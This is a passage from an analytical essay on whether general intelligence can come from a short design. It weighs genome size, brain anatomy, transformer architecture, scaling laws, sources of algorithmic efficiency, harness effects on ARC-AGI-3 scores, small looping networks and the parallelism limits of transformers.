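General-purpose modules cannot do much unless something determines where each one sends its output. Cannell assigns this job to the basal ganglia. In his simplest version of the idea, N modules have N² possible routes between them, and a control network uses a compressed summary of what all the modules are doing to set a number for each route. The signal on a route is multiplied by its number, so zero closes the route and one leaves it open. By changing these numbers over time, the network can chain modules into a procedure, such as looking at a row of objects, holding a count in memory and saying the total.

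With 100 modules there are 10,000 routes, and if every control unit connects to every other, the control network needs 100 million (10,000²) connections. With 1,000 modules, it would need a trillion. Cannell therefore expects the real network to be sparse, and he says he is unsure whether the basal ganglia route signals this way. The basal ganglia also have to learn from reward, which the simple version leaves out.

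The model's control structure is simple enough to describe in a paragraph. But all vertebrates, including fish, have basal ganglia. If Cannell is right about what the basal ganglia do, this control structure existed for hundreds of millions of years without producing general intelligence, so it cannot be sufficient. He would presumably agree, because he attributes most of the difference to the size of the cortex and to what people learn.

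### How much the genome can specify

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each has four possibilities, which take 2 bits to record, so the genome has about 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes, to specify the whole body, including the brain.

Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, compares the genome's capacity with the size of a complete list of the brain's connections. He assumes 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 synapses each, which gives 10¹⁴ connections. Identifying the target of each connection takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits, so the list would need about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, even without recording connection strengths. This is about 600,000 times the genome's capacity, a ratio Zador rounds up to six orders of magnitude.

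The genome of a small enough animal could list every connection between its neurons. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses. At roughly 8 bits per synapse, the list would take about 7 kilobytes, and the wiring is largely the same in worms of the same inbred strain. A mammal's genome has room only for rules for growing the wiring, a limit that Zador calls the genomic bottleneck. The shortest rules, such as connecting each neuron to its four nearest neighbours, would not produce an interesting brain.

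Cannell and Zador agree about this limit but draw nearly opposite conclusions from it. Cannell concludes that a genome with so little room must mainly specify a learner. He also argues that every extra bit uses energy, because cells copy it throughout the animal's life, and that selection finds shorter solutions more easily. Zador thinks that most animal behaviour is innate and that the genome specifies it in compressed form. Spiders hunt as soon as they are born, and a colt can walk within hours. Different species of deer mice dig differently shaped burrows, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of another species still digs like its biological parents. Selection should often favour innate behaviour. If two animals eventually reach the same level, one that starts life at 98 per cent of its adult performance will usually outcompete one that starts at 50 per cent and needs a month to catch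 up.

In *Encoding Innate Ability Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2023), researchers compressed the weights of several artificial neural networks by several orders of magnitude, losing some detail. Networks rebuilt from the compressed weights could perform nearly as well as the fully trained originals before any training of their own. On complex problems, the compressed version also helped networks learn new tasks. So the genome's small size doesn't show that the newborn brain is a blank slate. The experiment supports premise 1 in another way, because a description much shorter than the finished network can preserve most of what the network does. But the researchers compressed networks that had already learned, and the tasks were narrow and far from general intelligence.

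The bottleneck also doesn't show that the design is simple in any everyday sense. A description of 6.2 billion bits is about 20 million times as long as a 300-bit design, which would already be too long for a blind search to find. The 6.2 billion bits are only an upper limit, because much of the genome has no known function and much of the rest builds other organs or keeps cells alive. Genome length is also a poor guide to an animal's complexity. The marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as long as the human one, and nobody thinks its brain is 40 times as complicated. The lungfish is also a difficulty for Cannell's argument about energy, since it evidently survives despite the energy needed to copy all that DNA.

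A common objection is that the genome is only part of the starting design. A fertilised egg also contains membranes, proteins and the machinery that reads DNA, and a mammalian embryo develops inside a mother whose body controls its temperature and chemistry. Some of development also follows from physics, because molecules spread out and cells stick together without further instructions. Anyone rewriting the genome as a computer program would have to supply the missing parts or find a way to do without them.

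Nobody has measured how much the cell's machinery would add. It may not add much, because the same machinery also builds livers and lungs, so most of it is unlikely to be specific to intelligence. An engineer could copy a neuron's learning rule without copying its metabolism. The part of the design that matters for intelligence could therefore be well below 775 megabytes, even after allowing for the cell, but this estimate rests only on general considerations.

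It is also easy to overstate how much learning adds. Cannell puts the learned share of the adult mind, measured in bits, at 99.999 per cent. But wiring details that do not come from the genome may come from chance as well as experience, and a synapse that formed at random holds no knowledge. To learn 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits of wiring, a person would have to retain about four million bits every second for the first thirty years of life, so much of the detail is more likely to be accidental or redundant.

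### The short time since the split from chimpanzees

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated six or seven million years ago, or roughly a quarter of a million human generations. The two genomes differ at about 35 million single letters, and about half of these changed on the human side. A compressed list of the human changes would take about 23 megabytes, ignoring insertions and deletions, and most of the changes probably have no effect. Byrnes argues from this short history that the human brain cannot contain much that is new, yet humans invented farming, computers and rockets without any change to the brain's design.

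The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel has provided some of the best evidence that the difference is largely one of size. She dissolves brain tissue into a liquid and counts the cell nuclei in samples of it. In 2009, her group reported that an adult human brain has about 86 billion neurons, about 16 billion of them in the cortex. Neurons are more thinly spread in larger rodent brains, but in primates their density stays roughly constant as brains get larger. By this measure, the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain, with about as many neurons as the primate pattern predicts for its size.

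However, cell counts do not show how the cells are connected, and the total alone predicts little about intelligence. An African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a human, but nearly all of them are in its cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain best known for coordinating movement. Herculano-Houzel's group has also found that the cortex is less uniform than it once seemed. A 1980 count found similar numbers of cells beneath patches of cortex of the same size in animals from mice to humans, except in the primary visual area of primates. The group found that the number beneath a square millimetre varied by a factor of three across nine primate species.

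Zador reaches a conclusion similar to Byrnes's by looking at a longer period of evolution. He knows of no evidence that the human brain uses a basic principle that a mouse's brain lacks. Placental mammals already had the basic organisation of the neocortex about 100 million years ago, so he suggests that human intelligence may be a small step from a mouse's.

This supports premise 3 more than premise 1. It suggests that enlarging a primate brain, with modest changes, was enough to reach human intelligence, but it doesn't show that the primate brain was simple. Similarly, the latest change to a large program may be only a few lines long, but it would be useless without the millions of lines written earlier. An engineer who starts from nothing has to build the equivalent of the mouse brain as well as the final step.

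The argument from recent history gives premise 2 some support. Modern humans have existed for a few hundred thousand years, and for most of that time they had neither farms nor writing. Since then, the knowledge people pass on to one another has changed much more than the design of their brains.

### The case for many mechanisms

Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two founders of evolutionary psychology, think the mind consists of many programs that evolved to solve particular problems, such as recognising faces, finding food and choosing a mate. They compare studying an organism to taking apart an unfamiliar machine whose many different parts make sense only through what they do together. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) quotes them as writing that evolution has "no privileged tendency" to build simple and general principles into its designs.

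Yudkowsky, who later became one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, accepted this and applied it to AI. In this essay, published as a book chapter in 2007, he called intelligence "the complex expression of a complex set of principles". He compared the mind's subsystems to organs such as the heart, which an animal needs to chase prey even though the heart is not specialised for chasing. The mind may need subsystems for internal jobs such as forming memories, and removing one might stop the whole system working instead of making it slightly worse. He warned that AI researchers suffered from "physics envy", the hope that a single principle such as parallelism or logic would explain everything. He thought that knowing brains are made of neurons was no more help in building a mind than knowing bicycles are made of atoms is in building a bicycle.

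Yudkowsky also explained that the short time since the split from chimpanzees could mislead, because the ancestors of humans already had very complex brains before they had general intelligence, and natural selection built the last steps on top of that complexity. The important comparison for AI, in his view, is between a human and an amoeba. He allowed that a first AI could be primitive but did not think it could be architecturally simple, because even a primitive mind would need the right set of subsystems.

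Yudkowsky's argument is a good reply to anyone who infers a short design from the last few million years of evolution, but it is weaker as evidence that the design must be long. Selection may not favour simplicity for its own sake, but the genome limits how much selection can build in, and a learner can develop specialised subsystems that no gene describes. Yudkowsky wrote that AI would need "a tremendous amount of functional complexity", but he didn't show how much of it has to be present before learning starts.

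Faces are a useful test case because people who lose a particular patch of cortex have permanent trouble recognising them. Zador reports that babies can tell faces apart soon after birth, and that monkeys raised without seeing any faces still prefer them when they first do. Some of the ability is therefore innate. But every person has to learn whose face is whose, and Yudkowsky cites evidence that the same brain system may also serve other kinds of fine visual expertise. Zador explains this combination by proposing that genes provide a scaffold for learning. He gives a similar account of the cells that map an animal's surroundings, which are active when a young rat first explores outside its nest, although the map they form depends on the place. A scaffold like this could take little information to specify, but each one makes the design longer.

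Anatomical studies have found a lot of variety in the human brain. *Structural Connectivity Differences Reflect Microstructural Heterogeneity of the Human Insular Cortex* (Quabs, Bittner and Caspers, 2025) examines the insula, a part of the cortex hidden in a fold at the side of the brain. The insula contains 16 areas with distinct cell structure, which the researchers grouped into six clusters with different connections, using scans of two groups of 914 and 204 people. In 2023, Siletti and colleagues used the genes active in more than three million cell nuclei to sort the cells of the human brain into 461 clusters and 3,313 subclusters. These counts depend on where researchers set the boundaries between groups, and a cell type defined by its genes does not necessarily have a distinct function. Even so, the counts are hard to reconcile with the idea that the brain is made of a single kind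 of part.

Siletti's group found much of the variety among neurons below the cortex, in the midbrain and hindbrain. This fits the view of Byrnes, who expects brain-like AI to need very little computing power but doesn't think the whole brain is simple. He treats the cortex as a more or less uniform learner that starts out random, and estimates that about 96 per cent of the human brain by volume learns from scratch. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains many innate circuits for specific functions, such as producing hunger, pain, fear and an interest in other people. In his account, these circuits supply the rewards that train the learning parts of the brain. Cannell describes a similar structure, with six main subsystems and a rather complex reward system.

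The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. Advocates of a simple learner accept that the brain has a fair amount of innate machinery, and Zador, who stresses innate behaviour, accepts that the cortex may repeat one basic circuit. They disagree about whether the innate machinery is needed for intelligence itself or mainly gives an animal its goals. Removing the innate circuits from a developing brain and seeing what it could still learn would help settle this, but the animal would probably not survive.

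### What remains of premises 1 and 2

The brain supports premise 1 if "short" means short compared with the finished system. Less than a gigabyte of DNA, plus a cell to read it, is enough to start a general intelligence that runs in real time. The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that a single learning rule of a page or two produces human ability, because even the accounts most favorable to that claim require several different structures and a reward system. But it doesn't refute the claim for machines, because natural selection produced only one working design, which also had to keep an animal alive, and a design without that constraint could be much shorter.

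Premise 2 holds up better but needs a correction. The genome could list at most about one connection in 600,000, so nearly all the wiring detail must come from repeated growth rules, experience or chance, in unknown proportions. But the number of bits needed to specify a circuit is a poor measure of its importance. The circuits that make sugar pleasant and pain unpleasant are a tiny part of the brain, yet they influence almost everything a child learns. Engineers who copied only the cortex's learning rule would need a substitute for these circuits.

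## What large neural networks show

Nobody can write out the brain's design, so researchers can only estimate its length from the genome. The design of a large language model is easier to measure because people wrote its code. These models are neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of a text, and they can now write software, solve research problems in mathematics and play unfamiliar games. They are the best evidence so far that a system with a short, repetitive design can acquire a wide range of abilities, but people disagree about how much the design contributes to those abilities.

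### The transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of network that Vaswani and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. The length of each list is the network's width. The lists then pass through a stack of blocks, or layers, that all have the same design.

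Each block starts with attention, which lets a token gather information from the text before it. The block multiplies every token's list by three tables of weights to produce a query, a key and a value. It then compares the current token's query with the key of each token so far and gives each pair a score, s, which is higher when the two match better. Token j contributes its value in the proportion

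exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + …)

If there are only two tokens, with scores of 2 and 0, the first contributes e²/(e² + 1), or 88 per cent, of the mixture. After attention, a small network processes each token's list separately. After the final block, the transformer converts the last token's list into a probability for each possible next token.

Attention does much the same job as the router in Cannell's model of the brain, because it sets a number for every possible route between tokens. But every block has its own attention, so no single component does all the routing. The learning rule, gradient descent, is also the same throughout the network. Training calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error.

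GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, shows how few numbers specify such a network. It has 96 blocks and a width of 12,288. In each block, attention uses four square tables of weights, three for the queries, keys and values and one to recombine the results, which makes 4 × width² weights. The small network expands each list to four times its width and shrinks it again, which takes another 8 × width². The total is

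12 × layers × width² = 12 × 96 × 12,288² ≈ 174 billion

OpenAI reports 175 billion weights, and most of the difference comes from the table that turns tokens into numbers. At 16 bits per weight, the trained network takes up about 2.8 × 10¹² bits.

The code is far smaller than the weights. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's program nanoGPT defines a network of this family in about 300 lines and trains it with about 300 more. At 40 characters a line, that is roughly 200,000 bits, or one bit of code for every 14 million bits of weights.

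The line count leaves out the libraries that multiply the tables and calculate the changes to the weights, the software that divides the work among thousands of chips, and the chips themselves. The program can still be short without the libraries. Karpathy later wrote one of about 1,000 lines in plain C that trains GPT-2, GPT-3's smaller predecessor. The libraries mainly save programmers work and make training faster.

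The training text is a more serious omission. GPT-3 learned from about 300 billion tokens, roughly two thousand times as much language as a child hears by adolescence, which is commonly estimated at 100 million words. People who already had general intelligence wrote most of the training text, which raises the same problem as the company of a thousand people. A short program that needs so much human writing to become capable is weaker evidence for premise 1 than one that could become capable without it.

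### Scaling laws

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning from rewards, made the best-known argument for simple designs in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He saw that over seventy years of AI research, researchers had repeatedly made quick progress by building their own knowledge of a problem into a program, but a more general method that used more computation eventually overtook them. In 1997, for example, a chess program that searched enormous numbers of positions beat the world champion, which disappointed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. Sutton named search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with more computation. He thought the contents of a mind were too complex to write in by hand, so builders should supply only the methods for finding them.

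This amounts to premises 2 and 3, though Sutton supported them with examples and didn't measure how quickly performance improves. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI did so a year later in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They found that a transformer's error fell smoothly as they increased its size, its data and its compute, while its exact proportions made little difference. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind then trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula, now known as the Chinchilla law, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

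L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of e⁻², or about one in seven.

- E is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The fitted value was 1.69.
- A/N^α is the penalty for having only N weights, with A = 406.4 and α = 0.34.
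- B/D^β is the penalty for having seen only D tokens, with B = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

For GPT-3, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.06 + 0.25 = 2.00. The penalty for limited data is about four times the penalty for limited size, so GPT-3 was too large for the amount of text it was trained on. Hoffmann's group trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. For Chinchilla, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. Chinchilla outperformed the group's earlier model, which had four times as many weights and used about the same compute. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gets different constants from the same data but also recommends about 20 tokens per weight.

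The formula predicts steeply diminishing returns. Halving the penalty for limited size takes nearly eight times as many weights, and halving the penalty for limited data takes about twelve times as much text. The formula predicts only the loss on text, and a small fall in loss can come with a large change in what a model can do, or with hardly any change.

Measured ability has still kept rising. The research institute Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to its pages *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra*, the best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. This supports premise 3, but the index doesn't separate the causes of the rise. Since 2024, developers have also trained models to reason at length before answering,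 by rewarding answers that a program can check. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* suggests that this change probably produced the largest single jump in performance of recent years. It also says that nobody has cleanly measured how the benefit depends on scale, though several studies find that the method works poorly on small models.

### Rival architectures

If simplicity and scale explain the success of transformers, other simple designs should also succeed at scale. Several have come close to matching transformers. Mamba, which Gu and Dao introduced in 2023, replaces attention with a fixed-size summary of the text that it updates after every token. The computation it needs therefore grows in proportion to the length of the text, whereas the computation for attention grows with the square of the length. In the same year, Peng and colleagues scaled a related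 design, RWKV, to 14 billion weights and reported results on a par with transformers of similar size. In 2024, Beck and colleagues introduced xLSTM, an enlarged version of the LSTM, a network from the 1990s that reads text one step at a time and learns what to store and forget. xLSTM also compared well with transformers.

But a fixed-size summary cannot hold everything. In *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024), Waleffe and colleagues compared models with 8 billion weights trained on the same data. Pure Mamba models matched or beat the transformer on many tasks but did worse at copying or looking up details from earlier in the text. A hybrid with attention in about 7 per cent of its layers beat the transformer on all twelve standard tests.

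These results make it more likely that many designs work, which would make a working design much easier to find. But the rivals have a lot in common with the transformer. They also learn by gradient descent to predict the next token of much the same text, and some keep the transformer's small networks. Their similar scores could mean that the choice of architecture hardly matters, or that this way of training limits them all.

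Simple designs do not all scale equally well. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers with ordinary LSTMs trained at a range of sizes. To reach an easy loss target, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. To reach a harder one, it needed 29 times as much, and the gap kept growing. Both designs can be described on a textbook page, so how short a design is tells us little about how much it will gain from more compute.

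### Where the efficiency gains came from

Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated from hundreds of published models that the compute needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's group was trying to explain this much-cited estimate. If thousands of separate inventions produced the improvement, a modern language model would have a rather long design, even if the code for its basic block is short.

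The group removed well-known improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much extra compute it then needed. For most of them, the increase was less than a factor of two. Together, the improvements since the LSTM reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying their separate effects would have given 21.7. The gains therefore overlap, so multiplying those claimed in separate papers overstates progress.

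Two changes mattered much more at large scale. The researchers extrapolated to the compute that developers used in 2023 and estimated that switching from LSTMs to transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. Chinchilla's correction to the balance of model size and data reduced it by another factor of 3.7, and everything else they counted by about 2.6. The combined reduction is roughly 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer accounts for 72 per cent of it, and the two changes together account for 88 per cent.

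The extrapolation is long, because the largest network in these experiments had only 29 million weights, about a six-thousandth of GPT-3's. The researchers also acknowledge that better settings for the LSTM might narrow the gap. The 22,000 they set out to explain is still 6.5 times their total, so better data and many small inventions could account for the rest. Forethought suggests that Gundlach's group may also have underestimated mixture-of-experts, a design in which each block contains many alternative small networks and sends each token to only a few of them. The group assigned it a constant factor of two, but two later studies estimated factors of 7 at 10²² FLOP and 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP. Estimates that high would make mixture-of-experts a third important change, and it is also simple to describe.

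If this picture is right, the part of the design that matters most is short, and people found it in a few large steps. The next step may also be hard to spot, because an architecture that looks only slightly better than its rivals in a small experiment, or even worse, can be far better at scale. Researchers without much compute might discard a design that works, and people watching only small experiments might not recognise a dangerous one.

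Byrnes reached a similar conclusion in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), though he stressed that he had no experience training language models. He guessed that, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, changes to the core learning algorithm had improved efficiency by less than a factor of ten since 2018. His estimate excluded other kinds of progress, such as methods for handling longer texts, tuning for particular hardware, and better data.

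Byrnes's main example is nanochat, a more recent program by Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, while training nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggested that cheaper hardware might explain a factor of 6, better learning algorithms 5, better use of the hardware 2.5 and better data 8. He chose these guesses to fit the total, but they show that data could have contributed more than algorithms even to a large fall in training cost.

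Other estimates are much higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the compute needed to reach an existing level of ability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 a year, depending on the method. It forecasts a factor of 20 for the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as "algorithmic progress". As Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains, the term commonly includes better data, so a fast rate need not mean that the architecture has changed.

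### Data, engineering and the harness

The case against giving the design most of the credit therefore rests partly on data and partly on what developers do after the main training run. A reader of an earlier version of Byrnes's essay, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, objected that he had set aside the most important advances. The reader argued that training on checkable answers let models do advanced mathematics and programming far beyond GPT-3 and GPT-4, and that it lets a small model match a larger one trained without it.

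Engineering can also greatly reduce the computation needed for training. The final training run of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, used 2.788 million hours of chip time, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. A comparable model from Meta used 30.84 million hours on more powerful chips. Epoch attributes the difference to a more efficient form of attention, mixture-of-experts and less precise arithmetic. All of these modify a transformer, but they took skilled people a lot of work, and nanoGPT's 600 lines include none of them.

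The harness, the ordinary software that connects a model to its task, can matter almost as much as the model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares Astra's performance with two harnesses. The test, run by the organisation ARC Prize, is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, in which a player has to discover both the rules and the goal. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and summarises the history when it grows too long.

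| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's weights were the same in every run. As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no extra reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. The best adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the best Standard run.

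An experiment by OpenAI two months earlier suggests why. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the reasoning of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move and eventually discarded its earliest moves as well, so the model had to work the game out again each time. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised its score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent and cut its output to a sixth. OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra show an effect in the same direction.

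Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the Standard harness, where Sol had scored 7.8 per cent. Many people compared Sol's score with the 99.9 per cent that Astra scored on a different harness, but most of the improvement remains when the harness stays the same. The higher score therefore does not show that the harness produced the ability. OpenAI also trains its models to work with their past reasoning available, so some of the gap between Astra's two scores may come from taking away something the model had learned to depend on.

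Premise 1 depends on how much the harness adds to the length of the design. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old material add very little, because both are simple instructions and the model writes the summaries itself. Astra also wrote its own tools when ARC Prize gave it a place to run code. In one maze game it began with a program for finding routes, then added others for combat and for the movements of guards. A system that can build specialised tools when it needs them does not need a designer to supply them in advance. This fits the suggestion that Minsky's many mechanisms could be products of learning. Training on checkable answers is different, because people had to assemble the problems and the programs that mark them.

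ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of the world. Outsiders cannot count the lines of code behind a commercial model or inspect its training data. The published designs are short, but it is uncertain how far the newest systems have departed from them.

### Small networks that loop

Two projects from 2025 tested how much a very small network could do if it ran repeatedly on the same problem. Wang and colleagues built the *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, which has 27 million weights and two parts that exchange information. One part updates slowly and the other quickly, in imitation of the brain. After producing an answer, the network feeds its internal state back through itself to improve the answer. The researchers reported that it scored 40.3 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver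 must work out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids changing, then apply it to a new grid.

The model scored 32 per cent on ARC Prize's private puzzles but only 2 per cent on the harder ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize then changed parts of the model to find out what made it work. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that replacing the two brain-like parts with a transformer of similar size changed the score by only about five points. Repeatedly refining the answer helped much more, especially during training, as did extra practice puzzles made by rotating the grids and swapping their colours. When the model trained only on the examples that came with the test puzzles, it still scored 31 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the full version. Most of its success therefore came from practising on the puzzles it had to solve.

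Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau took the simplification further in *Less is More* (2025). Her Tiny Recursive Model uses a single two-layer network with 7 million weights, about 1/25,000 as many as GPT-3. She reported that it scored 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, and ARC Prize measured 40 and 6 per cent on its private puzzles. Large language models have since scored far higher on both benchmarks, but they are thousands of times larger.

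Neither model is anywhere near general intelligence, because each can only do the kind of puzzle it has practised. They show that running one small block many times can partly replace a large stack of blocks. They also show that inventors can be wrong about why their design works, since the feature that gave the *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* its name turned out to be nearly irrelevant. This gives premise 5 some support on a small scale, although ARC Prize found the error in only a few weeks. A larger system would be much harder to analyse.

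### Are language models the wrong design?

Some researchers think that no amount of scaling will turn a language model into a general intelligence. Yann LeCun, a deep-learning pioneer, still held this view in September 2026, when the magazine Alliancy quoted him calling such models "not a viable path" (*For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*). One of his older arguments is that errors accumulate. If a model has a chance e of going wrong at each token, the chance that n tokens are all right is (1 − e)ⁿ. At an error rate of one in a thousand, a 10,000-token answer has less than a one in 20,000 chance of being entirely right.

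The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that a wrong token ruins the answer and that the model can't go back and fix it. Models that reason at length often correct their mistakes. Astra's success in games that need long sequences of moves is hard to reconcile with the simple form of the argument.

LeCun's alternative, set out in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), would learn to predict abstract features of the world instead of exact words or pixels. It has six modules, including one that configures the others for each task. This control structure is more elaborate than a transformer's, but describing it would still take far less information than describing what the system would learn.

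Byrnes starts from the fact that people keep learning for decades, whereas a language model's weights normally stay fixed once people start using it. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), he imagines training a transformer to copy another program that is learning to play a video game by changing its weights over a million steps. The transformer's own weights no longer change after training, so it would have to reproduce the effect of all those changes within its temporary calculations. Byrnes thinks it could imitate a few steps of learning but not millions. Similarly, he thinks a language model can imitate what an expert knows, but not how someone develops a new field over years.

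Byrnes illustrates this by imagining a model that has never seen any linear algebra, the mathematics of tables of numbers and what they do to vectors. Someone gives it a textbook and asks questions that the book does not answer directly. The ideas in the book build on one another, but the network has only a fixed number of layers to make sense of them before it must produce its next token. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail, but nobody has run the experiment.

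Commenters replied that the model can write down what it has worked out and read it back, which gives it as many steps as it needs. With practice, it might learn to write explanations that its early layers can absorb quickly. Byrnes answered that such notes are only more text, and that someone who has not learned the subject would understand them no better than the textbook. But a good explanation can make understanding quicker, so the dispute is about how much new material a model can absorb this way, which an experiment could measure. Byrnes believes that language models cannot reach superintelligence, but he says that *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* makes a narrower argument and isn't meant to prove this.

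ARC-AGI-3 provides some evidence on this point. With the Standard harness, Astra had to rely on its own notes, and it recorded the rules and plans for each game in a compact notation it invented as it played. With the adapter, it used fewer moves than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected the number of moves to remain a clear difference between people and AI. These results contradict the view that language models can only repeat what they have seen. They are less of a problem for Byrnes, because the rules of a puzzle game combine familiar ideas such as walls, keys and enemies, and are far easier to learn than a new field of mathematics.

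Developers are working on the same weakness. In Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicts that someone will solve continual learning "in a satisfying way" during 2026. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* describes a new test, ImprintBench, which checks whether a system can revise outdated beliefs and combine new facts with what it already knows, as well as memorise new information. A good score would weaken Byrnes's objection if the system stayed close to a language model, but it could prove him right if the system used a different learning algorithm that keeps changing its weights, which is the solution he expects.

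The dispute matters less to premise 1 than it may seem. Byrnes rejects language models because he thinks a simpler and far more efficient learner exists. People who expect language models to succeed also think a short design is enough, given a great deal of data and compute. They disagree about which design it is and how much compute it needs to run. If Byrnes is right, the most striking results of recent AI come from the wrong design and are weak evidence of how much compute the right one would need.

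Even if AI does need a new design, that design may not be far off. The blogger Scott Alexander argues this in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten, using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will likely last about as long again as it already has. The transformer was nine years old in 2026. On this rule, the chance of having no comparable breakthrough within t years is 9/(9 + t), which gives an even chance of one within nine years and a one-in-four chance within three. If the next step has to be as large as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, there is an even chance of it within sixteen years and a one-in-four chance within about five. The rule uses no information about AI except the date of the last breakthrough, and the answer depends on which breakthrough is chosen. The argument is still a fair reply to anyone who treats the need for a new design as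 proof that general intelligence is decades away.

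## What parallel units and parallel copies can add

Language models have become more capable as developers made them larger, which supports premise 3 for units inside one network. The premise also covers whole copies of a trained system, which are easier to add because they don't need to be trained again. In both cases, the gain depends on how much of the work can be done in parallel.

### Amdahl's law

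In 1967, the computer architect Gene Amdahl described a limit on what extra processors can do. Suppose a fraction p of a job can run in parallel and the rest has to run one step at a time. N processors then finish the job faster than one processor by a factor of

S = 1/((1 − p) + p/N)

If 95 per cent of a job's running time can be split among processors, 1,000 processors give a speed-up of 1/(0.05 + 0.00095), or about 20. A million processors are hardly faster, because the serial 5 per cent still takes as long as before. The formula also leaves out the time processors spend communicating, which can grow until adding processors slows the job down.

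Amdahl's formula assumes that the job stays the same size. In 1988, John Gustafson replied that people with more processors usually take on bigger jobs. If 1,000 processors spend 5 per cent of their time on serial work and 95 per cent on parallel work, one processor would need about 950 times as long to do the same work. Both calculations are correct for the jobs they assume. A thousand copies of an AI system could read a thousand times as many papers in a day as one copy, but they could not finish a proof a thousand times faster if each step depended on the one before.

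### Depth inside one network

An LSTM has to process tokens one at a time, but a transformer can process all the tokens in a training text at once because the whole text is already available. This lets training use thousands of chips in parallel. Only the passes through the transformer's blocks have to happen in order. GPT-3 uses the same 96 blocks whether its input is ten tokens long or two thousand, so a longer input gets more parallel computation but no more sequential steps.

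Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, showed how parallelism limits what transformers can compute. They compared transformers with circuits of threshold gates, each of which checks whether at least k of its inputs are on. If the precision of a transformer's numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, a circuit of fixed depth can imitate the transformer. Longer inputs make the circuit wider, but its depth, the longest chain of gates from input to output, stays the same. The class of problems that such circuits can solve is called TC⁰.

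Most experts believe, though nobody has proved, that TC⁰ leaves out many problems that ordinary programs solve in reasonable time, such as solving systems of linear equations. If so, a transformer that answers immediately must get some of these problems wrong once they are long enough, however well its developers train it. Merrill and Sabharwal suggested, more speculatively, that any design as parallel as the transformer would have similar limits, an idea they called the parallelism tradeoff. According to a 2026 survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, essentially all known results still place transformers that answer without intermediate steps inside TC⁰.

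The theorem is about arbitrarily long inputs, but a real network may be deep enough for every input it meets. Suppose someone shuffles five cups 10,000 times and the network has to give their final order. Combining neighbouring shuffles in pairs halves the list of shuffles each round, so 14 rounds are enough. A network with 96 blocks might manage that, even though no fixed number of blocks is likely to be enough for lists of every length.

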